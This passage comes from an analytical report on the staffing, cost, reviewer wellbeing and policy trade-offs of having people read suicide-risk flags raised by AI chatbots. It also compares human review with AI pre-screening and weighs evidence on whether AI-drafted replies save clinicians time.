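| 10.8 | 90% | 50 minutes | 9 | 70% |
| 11.4 | 95% | 100 minutes | 19 | 45% |

In theory, this reviewer could handle 12 flags an hour. To decide 95% of them within an hour, the reviewer can take only nine an hour and has to be idle a quarter of the time. If a manager fills that time with more work, the reviewer will miss the target.

A team of thousands can work closer to full capacity than a small one, because random peaks for one reviewer coincide with lulls for another. Size doesn't help when all the reviewers are busy at once, as can happen on the evening after a celebrity's suicide. If flags arrive 20% faster than the team can close them, after five hours a new flag will wait an hour for review. A team split by language also loses much of the advantage of size.

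One hour is ambitious by the standards of content moderation. Meta manually reviews every legal notice about illegal content on Facebook, and its median time to act on one was 9.2 hours.

The estimate of how many people the company needs rises from 31,500 to about 45,000 if a second person reads one flag in ten, reviewers are busy for 80% of their time on duty, half of them leave each year, and each replacement trains for four weeks.

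### What 45,000 reviewers would cost

Hourly pay for this kind of work varies widely. Data workers in Brazil, who label and sort material for AI systems, earn less than $2 on average, according to *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026). Sama's workers earned at most $2. Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* reports that Scale AI's platform offers at most $7.50 for training AI in Tagalog in the Philippines. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, found that typical advertised rates for law, medicine and finance roles open to Americans ranged from $24 to $300 in December 2026, depending on the platform.

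| Hourly pay | Example | Yearly wages for 45,000 people | Per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Sama's workers in Kenya, at most | $0.19 billion | $0.19 |
| $7.50 | AI training in Tagalog, at most | $0.70 billion | $0.70 |
| $15 | Google's search raters in the United States | $1.4 billion | $1.40 |
| $180 | American doctors training AI, at most | $16.8 billion | $16.80 |

The wages exclude managers, offices, software and employers' taxes, so the real cost would be higher. Even so, at a search rater's pay, having people read every flag would cost little more than a dollar per user per year. Divided among ChatGPT's subscribers, who passed 100 million in 2026, it would cost $14 each. A company of that size can't credibly claim that it is unable to afford this.

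Finding enough qualified people is harder. Suppose general reviewers read every flag and pass a quarter of them to a clinician, who spends ten minutes on each. The clinical reviews alone would take about 15,700 full-time clinicians, equal to more than 60% of Grow Therapy's network, and the country is already short of mental health professionals. The company could also recruit in other countries, but they have shortages too, and clinicians there may not know how to reach help near the user.

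Low pay also lowers the quality of review. Reviewers who earn more by finishing faster have a reason to skim, and contractors with high staff turnover have few experienced reviewers. Outsourcing also spreads confidential conversations across more companies. Dias notes that technology companies often don't disclose which data firms they use. Users may therefore have no way to find out who reads what they wrote.

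### How many moderators the platforms employ

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to report how many people moderate their content. According to Social Media Today, TikTok had 3,738 moderators for its 189 million EU users in its August 2026 report, down from 6,354 in October 2024, and Meta's number fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 within 2026.

TikTok now has about one moderator for every 50,600 EU users. If it still had as many moderators as in 2024, it would have one for every 30,000. Reading every flag in the example would take one reviewer for every 31,700 users, or one for every 22,000 with the extras. A large platform has therefore already employed roughly enough people per user to read every flag, though they judged videos and comments and did not have to decide whether to alert a parent.

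The reported moderator counts need careful reading. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) warns that adding up the counts for each language can include a moderator who speaks three languages three times. Meta's Spanish and Portuguese teams, which make up about two thirds of its 2025 list, also review content from outside the EU. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators who work in no particular language but did not explain what they do.

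The decline since 2024 is partly due to companies choosing to use AI instead of human moderators. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that dismissed moderators are fighting the cuts. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside firms such as Accenture for moderation (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). Chatbot companies can therefore hire reviewers from a growing pool of people who have done similar work.

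### Whether AI drafts save clinicians time

When clinicians check every AI answer, the AI lets a clinic serve more patients only if checking an answer takes less time than writing one. The evidence so far on replies to patients is discouraging.

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, timed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital who sent 919 replies in 2024. The clinicians could start each reply from a GPT-4 draft or a blank page. The table gives median times, so the two parts do not add up to the total.

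| | Blank page | Draft, with a substantial part kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before starting the reply | 34 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Writing or editing | 88 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total | 157 seconds | 153 seconds |

The clinicians wrote less but read more, and the difference in total time was not statistically significant. In more than half the cases where they opened a draft, they discarded nearly all of it and took 171 seconds. They chose when to use a draft, so the messages in each group may have differed in difficulty.

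American studies of similar tools also found no time savings. In one with 122 doctors, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, access to drafts was associated with longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, clinicians saved no time but reported less strain and emotional exhaustion. Less exhausted staff may stay in the job longer, which would be valuable to a clinic that has trouble hiring.

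A draft also saves nothing if the clinician doesn't use it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used only 12% to about 36% of the drafts in the live trials it covered.

AI saves more time on clinical notes. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a study from an orthopaedic office, doctors took 55 seconds to edit an AI-written note and 81 seconds to write one themselves. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pooled 17 studies and found clear savings on average, even with editing, though results varied widely. The difference is probably because a doctor who has just seen the patient knows what the note should contain, while someone who opens a stranger's message first has to work out what is going on, and a draft doesn't shorten that step.

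Health professionals' estimates of how much time AI saves them are unreliable. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* found that those who used generative AI believed it saved them about 26 minutes a day, but their documentation burden did not differ significantly from that of non-users.

Most of these trials used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may save more time because better drafts need less editing, as g-AMIE's 40% reduction suggests. But doctors can also save time by no longer checking the drafts, and a faster reply is a real saving only if the reviewer still catches the errors. A clinic that measures time should therefore plant errors in the same drafts.

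### A clinic with 400 patients

The same formula gives very different results for a small service. Suppose a clinic offers a supportive chatbot to 400 patients, 5% of whom are at risk. Suppose each patient sends 65 messages a week, the average in the Therabot trial, and the detector is as accurate as before.

| What clinicians read | Cases per week | Minutes per case | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
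| Every message | 26,000 | 1 | 433 |
| One conversation per patient | 400 | 5 | 33 |
| Every flag | 22 | 5 | 1.8 |

Reading every message would take more than 14 full-time clinicians, or one for every 28 patients. At that ratio, it might make as much sense for the clinicians to provide the therapy themselves. Reading one conversation per patient per week would take slightly more than one full-time clinician, which a clinic might be able to afford for a new tool or its most vulnerable patients.

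The flags take less than two hours a week to review, but they can arrive at any time. Having someone available day and night still requires 5.6 people, who would spend about 99% of their time on duty waiting. Twenty clinics of this size could share one post, and its reviewers would still be free most of the time. The reviewers would need access to each clinic's contact details and safety plans for patients, because a reviewer who knows nothing about the patient can do little more than suggest a crisis line.

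Small companies face the same problem. A start-up with 10,000 users and the original detector would get about 113 flags a week, which would take about nine hours to read. Keeping a reviewer on duty round the clock at $15 an hour would cost about $17 per user per year, 12 times as much as at the giant service. A law that required every provider to employ its own night staff would therefore favour the largest companies, unless it allowed providers to share review services.

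Approving each answer is most affordable when a service produces one important document per patient. If a doctor takes three minutes to check a prescription renewal, 1,000 renewals a week require 50 hours of work, which is less than two full-time jobs. At $180 an hour, and allowing for the usual unproductive time, each check costs about $12. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that nurses in Taiwan needed about 100 seconds to review, correct and confirm an AI-written handover report, so three minutes is a plausible allowance for a routine document.

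### Harm to the people who read

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag reads 360 flagged conversations a week. At 12% precision, about 43 of these come from people at risk. Many of the false alarms contain violent fiction or other upsetting material.

The best evidence on how this work affects people comes from social media moderators. Rzeczpospolita's *Moderatorka treści online o ciemnych stronach swojej pracy* (2026) describes a 2025 Middlesex University study in which more than a quarter of content reviewers encountered distressing material daily and more than a fifth weekly. Moderators suffer from conditions including anxiety, depression, poor sleep and burnout. Tom Hegarty of Foxglove, a British group that supports moderators in lawsuits against platforms, told the newspaper that all 144 former Facebook moderators examined in Kenya were diagnosed with post-traumatic stress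 disorder.

The Kenyan figure may overstate how often moderators become ill, because people who come forward for an examination are probably worse affected than average and Foxglove is arguing a case. But 144 diagnoses among one contractor's former staff would be serious even if thousands of their colleagues were well. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports similar complaints from people who had moderated content for TikTok and ChatGPT.

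Most chatbot reviewers see text, which may be less disturbing than a video of a killing. But a reviewer of suicidal messages has to decide whether someone may die that night and often never learns what happened, while a social media moderator can remove a post and move on. Nobody seems to have measured which job is more distressing overall.

Psychological support for moderators varies a great deal. A former moderator in Morocco told Rzeczpospolita that applicants met a psychologist before being hired, four to six psychologists were always available to staff, and the weekly schedule included time for an optional session. Hegarty said that outsourced moderators usually got "wellness coaches" instead, who might suggest a walk or some knitting. Meta says its contracts with outside firms require psychological support, including individual and group sessions and help at any hour. In the United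 States, the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists missing mental health protections among data workers' complaints.

These accounts describe what employers offer but do not compare the health of staff who received it with that of staff who didn't. The case for particular measures therefore rests mostly on common sense. For instance, moderators should not lose pay for protecting themselves. They can skip some material, but according to Rzeczpospolita each skip lowers their accuracy score and can reduce their bonus. A company could exclude skipped cases from the score, mix suicide flags with lighter work, and tell reviewers when an alert led to help.

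Limiting exposure is likely to help, but it requires more reviewers. In the cost model, cutting the time each reviewer spends reading flags from 30 hours a week to 20 raises the number needed from 31,500 to 47,200. At $15 an hour, that adds about $490 million a year to the wage bill, or roughly 50 cents per user. AI can also limit exposure, which may be the strongest argument for automating part of the work. RTÉ quotes Meta's plan to let software take over repetitive reviews of graphic content. The remaining reviewers would then see a larger proportion of difficult cases, so they would need shorter shifts.

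### Getting more from each reviewer

Better precision reduces the cost of review the most. If the detector kept its sensitivity of 90% and raised its specificity from 99% to 99.9%, the number of flag reviewers would fall from 31,500 to 6,500 without the detector missing more people at risk. Reviewers would also waste less attention on false alarms. But real detectors usually gain specificity by missing more people.

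**AI pre-screening** is meant to reduce this workload by having a second model read each flag before a person does. Suppose it dismisses 90% of the false flags and wrongly dismisses 5% of the true ones. The company would then need about 6,300 reviewers instead of 31,500, and more than half of the flags they read would be real. But every week the software would close the cases of 67,500 people at risk without anyone looking at them. Whether that is acceptable depends on the alternative. If the company would never hire 31,500 reviewers, careful review may be possible only with pre-screening.

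Meta has replaced roughly half of its human review requests with language models and plans to go above 90% for some types of content, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The Financial Times expects this to save the company billions a year. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations. Some employees warn that the change is too fast, and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* mentions internal criticism that the models block or hide harmless content.

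Even if Meta's averages are correct, they may reveal little about suicide risk, because most moderation concerns other things. In the first half of 2025, before much of this change, spam made up almost half of the 23.8 million posts that Meta removed from Facebook in the EU. Software handled 99% of the spam removals, 68% of those for suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, and 11% of those for violence and incitement. A chatbot company should therefore ask for a pre-screener's results on the specific danger it will screen for.

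An AI checker can also share the blind spots of the model it checks. Suppose a chatbot makes 50 serious errors in 10,000 answers, and its checker caught 80% of the errors in a test. The company would expect ten errors to get through. But if 20 of the 50 occur because the chatbot doesn't recognise an indirect way of talking about suicide, a checker built on the same model may not recognise it either. If the checker misses those 20 and catches 80% of the other 30, then 26 errors get through. The test would not have revealed this problem if the people who wrote its sample errors had thought only of obvious ones.

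Training can also pass blind spots from people to software. According to heise online, Meta's moderation models learned partly from earlier decisions by human reviewers. They may therefore have learned the reviewers' mistakes. As people make fewer decisions, companies also have fewer new examples for correcting the models.

Using a checker from another developer reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because many models learn from similar text. Giving the checker different information can help more. A checker with access to a user's last three months of conversations may detect scattered hints that the chatbot missed in a single one. Testing before launch also helps. Meta has new moderation software record what it would have done with current content, and people grade those decisions before the software is allowed to act. After launch, people should keep reading a random sample of the dismissed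 flags. Reading 3,000 a week takes eight or nine reviewers, which any large company can afford.

Narrower products produce fewer dangerous conversations. A tutoring app that discusses only schoolwork needs fewer reviewers than a companion chatbot that encourages users to confide in it. Some pupils will still confide in the tutoring app, so it needs a crisis message and a way to flag them.

**Age limits** reduce review work less than they seem to. According to Common Sense Media, 67% of American 9- to 17-year-olds have used AI chatbots, and 40% named ChatGPT, although its terms exclude children under 13. The organisation wants OpenAI to keep all teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. That might protect many of them, but reviewers would still have to check adults' flags, and teenagers who gave a false age would lose the parental alerts they have now. Age limits also add work, because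 somebody has to review disputed ages.

**Handing cases to the user's own therapist** spreads the work across so many people that each has little extra to do. Scult and colleagues report that more than half of Grow Therapy's 25,000 clinicians have at least one client who uses the AI coach. The coach had 352,649 conversations in ten months, an average of fewer than three per month for each of these clinicians, and only a few lead to an alert. Therapists who don't want the extra responsibility can turn the coach off for one client or for all of them.

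But the arrangement works only for people who already have a therapist, and it moves the work from the company to that therapist, who may read alerts in the evening without pay. A provider that adopts it should pay the therapist for this time and name a substitute for nights and holidays.

### Whether a service that cannot afford review should operate

One view is that a company has to treat review as part of the cost of its product. A swimming pool that can't pay lifeguards has to close, even if most swimmers would have been fine and some have nowhere else to swim. On this view, a chatbot company that says its billion users are too many to look after created that problem by choosing to grow before it could provide the care, and it could still limit the functions that cause the danger.

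The opposing view is that such a rule would harm people already in trouble. Scult and colleagues argue that reviewing every output cannot work at the scale needed to close the gap between demand for mental health support and the supply of clinicians. Review also takes time that clinicians could spend on treatment. If each of the 15,700 clinicians in the example could instead treat 25 patients a week, checking a chatbot would take therapy away from about 390,000 people. A strict rule for careful companies may also lead users to switch to companies that take fewer precautions.

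The cost model settles part of this dispute, because the two sides often mean different kinds of review. Requiring people to approve every message would effectively ban open conversation at a large service and even at most clinics, and anyone who favours that result should argue openly for a ban. Having people read flags would cost a large company only a dollar or two per user per year at an American rater's pay, and a small company could share night reviewers with other companies. Neither has a good reason to offer emotional support and leave its flags unread.

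When a service flags more conversations than its reviewers can handle, or conversations too difficult for them, the company can raise the threshold for flagging, accept an AI pre-screener with regular human checks, or withdraw the function for the groups it can't protect. Each option leaves some people without help. Which one harms the fewest people depends on how dangerous the unreviewed conversations are and where users would otherwise turn. A company can investigate both by sampling conversations and asking its users.
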